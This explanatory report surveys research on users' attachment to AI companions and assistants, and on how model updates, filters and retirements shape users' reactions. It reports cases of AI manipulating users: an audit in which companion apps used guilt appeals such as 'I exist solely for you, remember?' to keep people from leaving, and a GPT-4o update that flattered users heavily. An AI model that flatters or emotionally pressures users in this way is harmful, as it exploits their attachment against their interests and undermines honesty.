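# Long-term attachment to AI systems and how it affects people's judgement of model behaviour

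## What can change in an AI that a person has come to know?

Some people who use one AI system for months, as a companion or working partner, become attached to it or dependent on it. Meanwhile, its developer retrains the model, rewrites its instructions, adds safety measures and eventually withdraws it. The people who know the system best notice these changes, object to them and sometimes grieve. Developers also use these reactions to find problems with a model, so it matters how much attachment affects what users report.

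In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. To one user, who had a ChatGPT companion named Rui, the companion was no longer the same character. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," the user wrote on X. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed this post and 1,481 others with the hashtag #Keep4o. In this case the model changed while ChatGPT kept running, but several other parts of ChatGPT could also change.

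### The layers of an AI product

A persona, the recognisable character that a user meets, results from the model, the developer's instructions to it, whatever the product has stored about the user, and the conversation so far. Other parts of the product control which model answers, what it may discuss and for how long. A developer can change each of these separately.

The model weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to any given text. In a post on sycophancy, OpenAI said that it takes a pre-trained base model and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which it rates the model's own responses and adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely. Another round of this training can change the model's tone and warmth in every conversation, even if its name stays the same.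 OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

The system prompt, or system instructions, is text that the developer places before each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that this text gives Claude, the company's assistant, current information and encourages certain behaviours, and that Anthropic updates it periodically. Revising it requires no training, and small wording changes can have large effects. In April 2025 a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that they complained at once. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes an OpenAI employee who traced unintended behaviour to the system message and announced new wording as a first fix. Soon afterwards OpenAI also restored an earlier version of the model itself, according to its post *Sycophancy in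 GPT‑4o*.

Safety filters check what the user writes or what the model produces, and they can block a subject without changing anything else. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, let teenagers keep talking to its characters but restricted romantic and mature conversation. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) lists this as one of 30 changes.

In ChatGPT, a router can change which model answers within a single chat. Willison (2025) reproduces a September 2025 explanation by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system may switch to a different model for one message when a conversation turns sensitive or emotional, and then switch back. OpenAI (2025) cited signs of acute distress as an example of what triggers the switch, so it tends to happen when the user is most upset.

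Stored memory is information about the user that the product keeps between conversations and gives to the model. At first, ChatGPT saved notes only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip, and the notes became outdated. According to OpenAI, since April 2025 a background process has also curated memories automatically from past chats. What the persona appears to know about a user can now change without anyone editing it.

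Usage limits cap the number of messages, the hours of conversation or the computation used for each reply. The app provides the interface, the sign-in and, in some products, a menu for choosing a model.

### Why a persona can outlast one change and not another

The model determines most of an AI's manner, including its rhythm, its humour, how quickly it offers comfort and when it pushes back. Memory supplies the shared past. If a developer replaces the model but keeps the memory, the companion can still have its name and a record of last month's quarrel, yet sound like a stranger. Wiping the memory instead preserves the familiar manner but removes what the companion had stored about the user.

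Instructions can make a new model behave somewhat more like the one it replaced. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises people who miss an old model to turn on memory, let Claude search past chats, and ask it to write instructions for itself based on the conversations they liked best. However, according to the guidance, these measures "can only go so far" toward reproducing a particular model.

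How much has to survive also depends on what the user takes the companion to be. The user who wrote about Rui tied him to GPT-4o, so no amount of stored memory would have helped. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users rebuilt their companions on other services. Lai, drawing on Jaime Banks's study of the closure, notes that people did this when the persona felt portable to them, and mourned a death when it felt bound to the app. Those who rebuilt thought they had kept the companion, even though they had lost the app and the company behind it. Engineers therefore can't tell whether users will feel that someone has gone just from knowing which layer will change.

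### Why users usually cannot tell which layer moved

A colder or more forgetful reply can come from nearly any layer of the system, and users see only the reply. A case from spring 2026 shows how hard it is even for the developer to find the cause. Programmers had complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in its coding products. On March 4 the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

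The API, which other software uses to call the same models, was unaffected, so the weights were not the cause. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and finding the bug took over a week. Users were right that something had changed, but they had little chance of working out from the replies alone that the causes were a setting, a bug and a sentence.

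Asking the AI helps a little in detecting a switch. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users were not otherwise told of the switch. The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025) reproduces OpenAI text describing a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a rerouted reply. Even a correct explanation may not remove a user's doubts. In another thread, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber reports that support staff attributed the switching to safety routing, but still suspects a bug.

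A model's name is also weak evidence that the model has stayed the same, because the version behind the name can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 24, 2026 describes a label, chat-latest, that points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users and says the underlying version "will be regularly updated". Users also can't always read the instructions a model receives. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, but doesn't publish the other versions.

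### Update, restriction, deprecation, retirement

Four words cover most of what developers do to a model or persona that people already use.

An *update* changes how the AI behaves while the product remains available, often under the same name. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%. A *restriction* keeps the AI available but limits what people may do with it, how much they may use it, or who may use it.

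A model still works between its *deprecation*, when the company announces that it will be withdrawn, and its *retirement*, when it stops being available. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days between the two for publicly released models. It announced the deprecation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and set its retirement for November 30. OpenAI, which calls retirement "shutdown", promises six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Its own list sometimes shows shorter notice, such as three months for two versions of GPT-4o that are due to shut down on January 14, 2027.

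These notice periods apply to the API and give businesses time to move their software. People who talk to a model in an app may get much less warning. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users almost immediately after announcing GPT-5.

### Six types of disruption

Do and colleagues sorted events by what the user loses, whereas developers' terms describe the state of a model. They started with 79 apps that each had at least a million downloads, searched for changes from November 2022 onwards, and added services that had since closed. This gave them 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

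| Type | Events | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or termination | 11 | The service, character or model that people talked to is gone | Soulmate shut down entirely |
| Restriction of availability or persistence | 7 | People get less interaction, or keep less of it | Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days |
| Restriction of scope | 5 | The channel stays open, but some kinds of conversation do not | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to other models |
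| Model-level change | 4 | A new or altered model drives the same companion | Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, and users found characters repetitive and out of character |
| Change of access | 2 | One way of reaching the companion closes | SpicyChat's iPhone app left the App Store, and users had to move to the web |
| Feature removal | 1 | One capability disappears | Replika removed erotic role-play |

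The type of change depends on what the user knew by name. Replacing the model behind a Character.AI character is a model-level change, because the character remains. Replacing GPT-4o is a withdrawal if people had been choosing it from a menu and talking to it by that name. In three of the 11 withdrawals, a single model or character disappeared from a platform that kept running.

The counts are a poor guide to how often each type of change happens. Apart from events that cut off access altogether, the catalogue includes only changes that users visibly objected to, so it leaves out updates that passed quietly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in about a year, which is more than the total number of model-level changes in the catalogue.

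Do and colleagues also coded each event for *relational discontinuity*, meaning that it removes or substantially restricts something users need to carry on the relationship. Twenty-two of the 30 events met this definition, and they were associated with larger immediate rises in several signs of distress in users' Reddit posts. All five restrictions of scope were among them, even though the service kept running each time. The two changes of access were not, because users could still reach the same companion at another address.

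### Why developers make these changes

The most common reason was safety or regulation, which accounted for 15 of the 30 events. Commercial or organisational trouble accounted for 11 and ordinary technical development for five. The figures add up to 31 because one withdrawal had both a safety or regulatory reason and a commercial one.

The reasons for the changes are somewhat related to their types. Every restriction of scope was for safety or regulatory reasons. Five of the seven restrictions of availability and six of the 11 withdrawals were for commercial reasons. One of those withdrawals was of Moxie, a children's companion robot, whose maker shut down after a funding round failed. Three of the four model-level changes came from technical development.

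"Safety or regulation" is a broad heading, though. It includes Character.AI's limits on minors, which the company imposed on its own judgement, and Replika's removal of erotic role-play under regulatory pressure. It also includes Character.AI's deletion of characters after copyright claims and an app's loss of its connection to a model because of the supplier's terms, both of which protected someone other than the user. Even without those two, many of the changes that users resented were attempts to protect users or obey the law. Resentment alone is therefore weak evidence that a change was a mistake, and a developer determined never to upset attached users would have to give up some safety measures.

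### Attachment and dependency

People can mind losing a model for two different reasons. *Relational attachment* is an emotional bond in which the user treats the AI as a particular individual whose loss would hurt. *Instrumental dependency* is reliance on one model because the user has built work habits, prompts and projects around it. A replacement that did the same work equally well would satisfy a dependent user but not an attached one, who would still have lost that particular AI.

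Neither requires a product sold for companionship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, regardless of what its designer intended or what practical uses it also has.

About 27% of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment, about 13% expressed dependency, and 6.3% expressed both. The overlap figure is imprecise because Lai's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under dependency, while the findings give it as an example of attachment. The two can also be hard to tell apart in the posts. One user, whose complaint was about lost work, wrote, "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business."

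Other behaviour is easily mistaken for attachment, so *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, set rules for what counts when sorting conversations. Under these rules, gratitude, friendly rapport over a task, a single moment of feeling understood and a preference for one tool do not count as attachment. Confiding a trauma counts only if the user also depends emotionally on the AI's responses or speaks of a relationship.

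Attachment to a particular model differs from brand loyalty, although the two have some of the same commercial effects. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which analysed Japanese users' reactions to the change, cites a finding from consumer research that emotional bonds slow the move to new products and make old ones costly to discontinue. But brand loyalty normally carries over to the brand's next product, whereas the #Keep4o users protested against a newer model from the same company in the same app.

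The comparison with celebrities is closer. Psychologists call a fan's one-sided bond with a public figure *parasocial*, and Lai applies the word to GPT-4o's users. The word fits because the bond may run only one way. Knox and colleagues require only that the AI appear to the human to gain support and care from the relationship, and take no position on whether it does. The word fits the interaction less well, because an AI persona answers the user, remembers their week and adjusts to their jokes, which a singer does not do for a fan. The user's own conversations therefore help to produce the character. Fans of a singer who changes style can also compare their impressions of the same public person, whereas nobody else had talked to that user's Rui.

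## How close do people get to AI systems, and how does it happen?

Replika is a companion app whose users create a named character and talk to it as a friend, partner or mentor. Roughly half of users treat the character as a romantic partner. The most devoted users report feeling closer to the character than to a close friend. Users of general assistants such as ChatGPT usually feel much less close to the assistant.

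### How Replika users rate their companions

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 101 Replika users compared their companion with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand and another app. They rated on a 100-point scale how far they could count on each one when things went wrong, and how satisfied they were with the relationship. To show how close they felt to each, they chose one of seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap, in which one circle stood for themselves.

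Replika scored above a close friend and below a close family member on all three measures. The paper's abstract says users feel closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend, which is a lower standard.

In a second study, 120 users imagined that Replika, a pet and several favourite things had ceased to exist. They then rated how much they would mourn each one and how much meaning their life would lose. Replika averaged 64 out of 100 on the two ratings combined, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. It also scored higher than a favourite app, car, voice assistant and video game character. Users rated disappointment separately, and Replika and a favourite app both scored about 75, so they expected to be about equally disappointed by either loss but to mourn Replika more. The hours people spent with each thing explained more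 of the variation in mourning than the kind of thing it was, so some of Replika's lead may come from heavy use.

These are predictions of grief by people who were still using the app. Recruitment also favoured enthusiasts. De Freitas and colleagues recruited the first group from four Reddit communities about Replika, and the second through the app's official Reddit and Discord channels, with help from its chief executive. People who had tried Replika and lost interest were unlikely to see either survey. The first group also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests that they were more reclusive than most people. De Freitas told Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, that he expected such users to react more strongly than the average person. A later version of De Freitas and colleagues' work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

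ChatGPT users answered a similar survey very differently, consistently ranking the assistant below all their human relationships (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). Replika may produce stronger bonds because of how it works, or because it attracts people who want a relationship with an AI. De Freitas told Boles he suspects both.

### Relationships that nobody planned

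Some people form romantic relationships with general assistants, often without having looked for one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. The posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems more often (36.7%) than with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%), although Replika users also have their own forums.

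Only 16.7% of the posts said how the relationship had started. In 10.2% of all posts it began unintentionally, and in 6.5% the person had deliberately sought companionship or support. Most of the unintentional relationships (6.6% of all posts) began while the person was using the AI to get something done. One member, who wrote "I wasn't looking for an AI companion," described months of creative projects, problem-solving and poetry with a companion called Mac.

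About three in five of the posts that gave an origin described a relationship that began by accident, but the true share may be different. Members face a good deal of ridicule, and a relationship they didn't seek may be easier to defend than one they did. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that these stories let members present themselves as rational people who discovered something unexpected. The researchers also used a language model to classify the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Their figure of 72.1% single users is even less reliable, because it includes posts that don't mention a partner.

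Still, the posts show that a working relationship with a general assistant can become romantic. Nearly 30% of the posts indicated more than six months of use.

### Liking an AI and wanting it

Forum posts and surveys can't show whether an AI's manner causes attachment, because people choose which AI to use and whether to keep using it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore randomly assigned people to different versions of the same model.

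The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, and trained a *steering vector*, a mathematical adjustment to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the replies more *relationship-seeking*, with more humour, more simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. Subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths of the vector to make five versions of the model, which otherwise had much the same abilities. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

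The trial distinguished *liking*, the pleasure people take in an experience, from *wanting*, the desire to go on with it. After each session, participants rated how engaging and likeable the AI was. The main measure of wanting was how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, partly because people liked the warm versions less and partly because they had grown fonder of the cold ones. Sadness at parting was six points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, fastest among people with a warm version, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people came to feel less understood by the AI.

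At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. People were twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. A month with a warm version of the AI made people more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced about one extra case for every 23 people, so most of those who showed the pattern would probably have shown it without a warm version. Combining a warm version with personal conversation had a larger effect, producing one extra case for every 11 people. The participants'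 month of short, scheduled chats was also a mild exposure compared with the hours some companion users spend each day.

Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and was lower at the maximum of 1.0, where the model's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same scale and placed the median 2025 release at 0.28, in the range where attachment was still rising with warmth.

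*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments that compared emotional conversations with an AI and with another person. People's preferences shifted even when they had not chosen the AI, although the AI's support was better only for those who had. Attachment can therefore begin in people who did not seek it, even if the strongest cases come from those who did.

### How the bond builds

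Companion apps answer at any hour, which makes frequent contact easy. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, an early analysis of Replika reviews, found that people valued Replika most when friends and family were busy. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to it daily, for minutes or hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others made it part of going to bed.

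With frequent contact, people start to confide in AI systems. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 39% of people who used AI for social or personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people. Confiding can also make people more comfortable confiding. In the trial, Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss personal matters with an AI and others to discuss politics. In the first week, the personal group was four points more comfortable sharing information about themselves, and by the fourth week the gap was nine points. The personal group also relied on the AI more, for instance by wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions.

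How the AI responds when someone confides in it also matters. Participants in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) named the AI's non-judgemental, understanding manner as one of the main reasons they had become attached. In the May 2026 survey, 55% said AI validated their feelings and 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much. These answers may describe much the same behaviour. A reply that comforts someone by taking their side can also be sycophantic, meaning it agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests.

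In the trial, giving the AI access to past chats had effects on attachment that were mostly too small to detect. Participants did notice the memory, rating it 84 out of 100 against 33 for versions without it, and came to see the AI as slightly more of a friend. Warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose past chats the model could not use, so some of the feeling of being known comes from the AI's manner. Users still talk as if remembered history matters. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, who lost most of a long conversation to a glitch, wrote of the companion, "He has no memory left." Four weeks is a short history, and losing a year of shared jokes may hurt even if having no memory in the first month did not.

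Finally, users put work into the persona. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI correct replies that sound too much like a default assistant and praise the ones that sound right. One member told newcomers about such corrections, "Do it consistently, and it becomes yours." Members also ask the companion to describe its own style, save the description, and paste it back into the settings when the character drifts. Another member designed a set of randomly generated moods, including hunger and how well the companion had slept, so that the companion would not always be the same.

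Most people do much less to shape their AI. In the May 2026 survey, 28% of those using AI for social or personal purposes had given it instructions about how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. It is hard to say how much this effort deepens the bond, since people who already care about a companion have more reason to put work into it. But someone who has spent months adjusting a character also stands to lose that work, because it doesn't come with a new model.

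### Are AI companions unusually strong objects of attachment?

De Freitas argues that these bonds are attachments in the psychological sense, and unusually strong ones. Attachment theory began as an account of infants' bonds with their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults, pets and objects. They usually identify attachment by four markers: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and gain confidence from it to explore and act on their own.

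The evidence for the first three markers is reasonable. Users keep up daily contact with their AI companions and expect to mourn losing them. In experiments De Freitas cites, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The evidence for the fourth marker is the weakest, as De Freitas acknowledges. A few studies report that using a companion helped people feel more connected to others, but they rarely compare it with other kinds of support.

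The claim that attachment to AI companions is unusually strong depends on a comparison of features. AI companions respond to the person, seem empathetic and sentient, are always available, validate feelings, don't appear to judge, and invite care in return. According to De Freitas, no other kind of attachment target has all seven features. Pets fall short on empathy and validation, and humans on availability and freedom from judgement.

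Having more of the features doesn't reliably mean a stronger bond. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than Replika, and they felt closer to close family members than to it. ChatGPT is also available at all hours and quick to reassure, yet its users ranked it below everyone they knew. The trial found weaker attachment when the researchers set warmth to the maximum. De Freitas cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. The evidence supports the narrower claim that devoted users bond more strongly with AI companions than with other products.

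De Freitas also argues that people are motivated to care for and protect others, as well as to seek comfort, and that a companion can appear to need them. An audit of five companion apps found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", and that these tactics kept people talking for longer. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in distress. Knox and colleagues' list of potentially harmful traits in AI companions includes a tendency to make users protective and the lack of a natural end to the relationship.

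Some r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts fit this account without any sign of a deliberate tactic. One woman, whose boyfriend had become uncomfortable with her AI companion, Cipher, thought that leaving Cipher "would break his heart". Another member worried about forcing a companion into a relationship. These posts show that people feel responsible for an AI, but not how much this feeling keeps them from leaving. De Freitas suggests a test in which researchers first make people more attached, which should make guilt appeals work better on them.

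### Long collaborations at work

A writer or programmer can come to depend on one model without feeling any of this. Lai found #Keep4o users who described spending time learning GPT-4o's quirks, developing prompts that worked with it and building their processes around the kind of output it gave. This knowledge is useful only while the model behaves the same way. A generally more capable replacement may still do worse with the old prompts, at least until the user learns to work with it.

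This familiarity may also help people notice change. In spring 2026, programmers complained about Claude before Anthropic had reproduced the problem in its own tests.

Warmth seems to matter less here. In the trial, people rated warm and cold versions as equally helpful, and the ratings barely changed over the month. This fits the idea that people judge usefulness separately from warmth. However, the participants were discussing personal or political topics, so the result may not carry over to work on a long novel or a large program. One person in the May 2026 survey saw AI as a tool customised to their preferences and said they would switch to a better one "with zero emotional response".

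Other people become fond of a system through work. Lai's #Keep4o users often wrote about GPT-4o's removal as if they had lost a trusted colleague. The comparison fits a long collaboration, because people value a colleague's dependability but also miss the particular person when they leave. But these users were writing during a protest over the removal, and people who had moved their projects to GPT-5 without trouble had little reason to join.

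Posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum suggest that practical and personal use have become more mixed. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), personal and emotional disclosures made up 16% of posts about daily or repeated use before GPT-4o's release and 28.8% afterwards. Among posts about ChatGPT's benefits, the share citing productivity stayed at about 23%, while the share citing mental health rose from 14% to 41%. People may just have become more willing to write about personal use, but the increase at least shows that regular users were discussing both kinds of use on the same forum.

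### How many people are attached?

Surveys find that emotional use of AI is fairly common and companionship less so. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that emotional support was more common among the young, at one in five adults under 30. In the table, the UK figures come from a survey that Kirk and colleagues gave their participants before the trial, the May 2026 figures from the survey of social and personal use, and the last row from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

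| Use or feeling | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots for tasks at work | 38% | Employed US adults, February 2026 |
| Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% | UK adults |
| Uses AI for those purposes daily | 4% | UK adults |
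| Feels emotionally connected to an AI tool | about 10% | US adult internet users, May 2026 |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | about 6% | US adult internet users, May 2026 |
| Shows signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a given week, 2025 |

The first five rows measure use rather than attachment. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice after an argument counts in the second row, whether or not they would miss the chatbot if it were gone. The work figure is even weaker evidence of dependency, because it doesn't show whether people rely on one model or switch freely between several.

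The two May 2026 figures come closer to measuring attachment. The survey found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for at least one social or personal purpose, but these purposes included entertainment, so that number is a poor measure of companionship. Within this group, 36% felt emotionally connected to an AI tool, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 24% would miss personal conversations with AI a lot. The table converts the 36% and 24% figures into shares of all adult internet users, assuming that people outside the group feel no such attachment.

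OpenAI's figure is far lower mainly because it covers only patterns that worry the company, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of other relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI also looks for signs of these patterns in a single week's conversations, so a contented user who would grieve for GPT-4o but never says so to ChatGPT would not count. The company warns that such rare signs are hard to detect and that the estimate may change. Even so, Gizmodo, a technology news site, calculated that OpenAI's 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people a week. Earlier research by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found no emotional cues in the vast majority of ChatGPT conversations. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations much of the time.

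People's own accounts of their attachment do not always match their questionnaire scores. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 45 participants scored higher on an attachment questionnaire at the end than at the start, but 21 of them disagreed that they had become emotionally attached. Some cited the AI's unnatural style or limited emotional intelligence. The questionnaire may have picked up ordinary familiarity, or these people may have been more attached than they realised. If they were, a survey that only asks people whether they are attached would miss them.

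## How do attached users explain a change in their AI?

Users who can't see which part of a product has changed still find an explanation, and they often explain the same change differently. Some think the company is holding their companion back, some think the companion has become someone else, and others see a software fault. This matters to developers because the explanation seems to be related to what users do next and what they report.

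### Replika in February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because the app had no age checks and could send sexual replies to children. Soon afterwards, users found that their companions refused erotic role-play, which was a paid feature. Vice reported that some companions answered advances with "let's change the subject", and that some no longer seemed to remember who the user was. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) quotes another stock reply, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

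The company explained very little. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and chief executive, announced "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit without describing them. One user complained in an open letter that "we are all speculating in the dark." The app also behaved inconsistently. When Vice tested it later that month, it mostly deflected sexual requests one Tuesday and suggested a make-out session the next day. The reason for the change is also disputed. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a response to the Italian order, but Kuyda told Tong that it had nothing to do with the order or investors.

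On March 24, Kuyda announced that anyone who had opened an account before February 1 could go back to the old version. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, quotes her telling users in the announcement that the common thread in their stories was that "your Replika changed, its personality was gone".

That is a much larger change than a block on one kind of conversation. People on the free version also noticed altered personalities, although role-play was officially a paid feature. Perhaps users took one refusal as a sign of a new character. But De Freitas and colleagues note that the company may have adjusted its filters several times, so some users may have experienced a broader change than the company described.

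Users also disagreed about what had become of the companion. Travis Butterworth, who had "married" a character named Lily Rose in the app, told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self", and added, "what breaks my heart is that she knows it." In his account, Lily Rose has survived and is suffering. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said "they basically lobotomized my Replika" and "the person I knew is gone." PC Gamer quotes a Reddit user who, addressing the companion directly, called it a "brain damaged husk" that Luka, the company that makes Replika, "keeps alive to lure me back".

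### When a companion stops being the same individual

De Freitas and colleagues attribute these reactions to *identity discontinuity*, the user's perception that the AI is no longer the same individual after a change. They take the idea from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored the question with thought experiments, and psychologists later put similar cases to ordinary people. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people saw a change in someone's moral character or personality as more disruptive to identity than a change in memories or desires. The same pattern appeared in how people saw loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. Changes that affect relationships seem especially disruptive.

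If people judge AI companions in the same way, a companion that turns cold should seem less like itself than one that forgets what happened last month. A filter on intimacy would then be a particularly bad change, because it alters how the companion treats the user. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for this in a supplementary experiment, where users rated coldness and the removal of erotic role-play as more disruptive to identity than the loss of facial expressions. But the experiment compared these changes with a superficial one, not with memory loss. Memory may also matter more to an AI's identity than to a person's. A friend with amnesia still has the same face and voice, whereas a text companion has little besides its manner and its record of the relationship.

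Most updates don't produce this reaction. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that this is because users have a picture of their particular companion and fit small oddities into it. In this theory, they conclude that the companion has gone only when an update changes several of its most telling traits at once and they can no longer explain the mismatches away. Grief and demands for restoration would follow that judgement. Nobody has yet tested this sequence directly.

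*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users shortly after the update, part of the same series of studies by De Freitas and colleagues. Users who saw a greater change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse wellbeing. De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 Reddit posts from after the update that a classifier had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, but only 40 described losing it altogether.

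### Can a way back prevent the loss, and can an improvement cause one?

The survey can't show that perceived discontinuity causes mourning, since the most attached users may report more of both. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which people who used companion apps imagined an update to their own companion. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much they felt the companion had lost its identity and how much they would mourn the original.

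In the first experiment, some of the 320 participants imagined that the companion thought and acted as before. Others imagined that it had "lost interest in any deep interactions" and turned them down when they wanted to spend time together, but was otherwise unchanged. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original.

Among participants with no option to go back, those who imagined a cold companion rated their mourning at 51, compared with 8 for those whose companion had not changed. Having the option lowered mourning over the cold companion to 39, but most of the effect of coldness remained. Among participants who had the option, those with a cold companion rated the loss of identity at 70, compared with 23 for those with an unchanged companion.

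De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the option to reverse a change makes people less likely to perceive a loss of identity. They had planned to test whether the option comforts people who already perceive one, but switched to this explanation after seeing the data. The evidence for the drop in mourning is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause.

The option had the opposite effect on people whose companion had not changed, raising their mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made participants wonder whether the update had altered something. If so, a company that offers to restore the "original" companion after a trivial update could lead users to think they have lost something.

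The second experiment, with 302 participants, tested improvements. One group imagined a companion whose language skills had improved, so that it followed the emotional context of what they said and stayed on topic. Another group imagined a companion that could now talk with more than 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. This second scenario came from the film *Her*, whose hero discovers the same about his AI companion.

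| Imagined update | Perceived loss of identity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better language skills | 46 | 21 |
| In love with hundreds of other users | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both upgraded companions were more capable than the original, but better language skills alone made the companion seem much less like the same individual. Mourning rose far less, by about seven points. Users can apparently feel they are meeting someone new without minding much, but they mind more when the change also damages the relationship. The third companion need not have treated them any differently. Participants had learned that the relationship was not exclusive, so a company could cause this kind of loss by revealing a fact about its product.

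Participants read short scenarios in which they were told that something had changed, whereas real users have to notice a change themselves and then live with it for weeks. Most participants in the first experiment thought of their companion as a friend and paid no subscription, so they were probably less invested than the Replika users grieving on Reddit. Random assignment shows that describing a companion as cold raises expected mourning. But participants answered the questions about perceived discontinuity and mourning on the same page, so we can't tell whether perceived discontinuity comes first.

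### Separating the companion from the machinery

The experiments don't address who or what caused the change, the question that occupied Replika's users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) builds a framework around that question from posts in five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika. The researchers collected 830,448 posts and kept the 307,717 that still had text. A language model flagged 86,551 of these as possibly describing a *discontinuation*, an event that disrupts someone's connection to an AI companion. The researchers read about 800 posts closely, in rounds, and stopped when two rounds in a row produced no new ideas.

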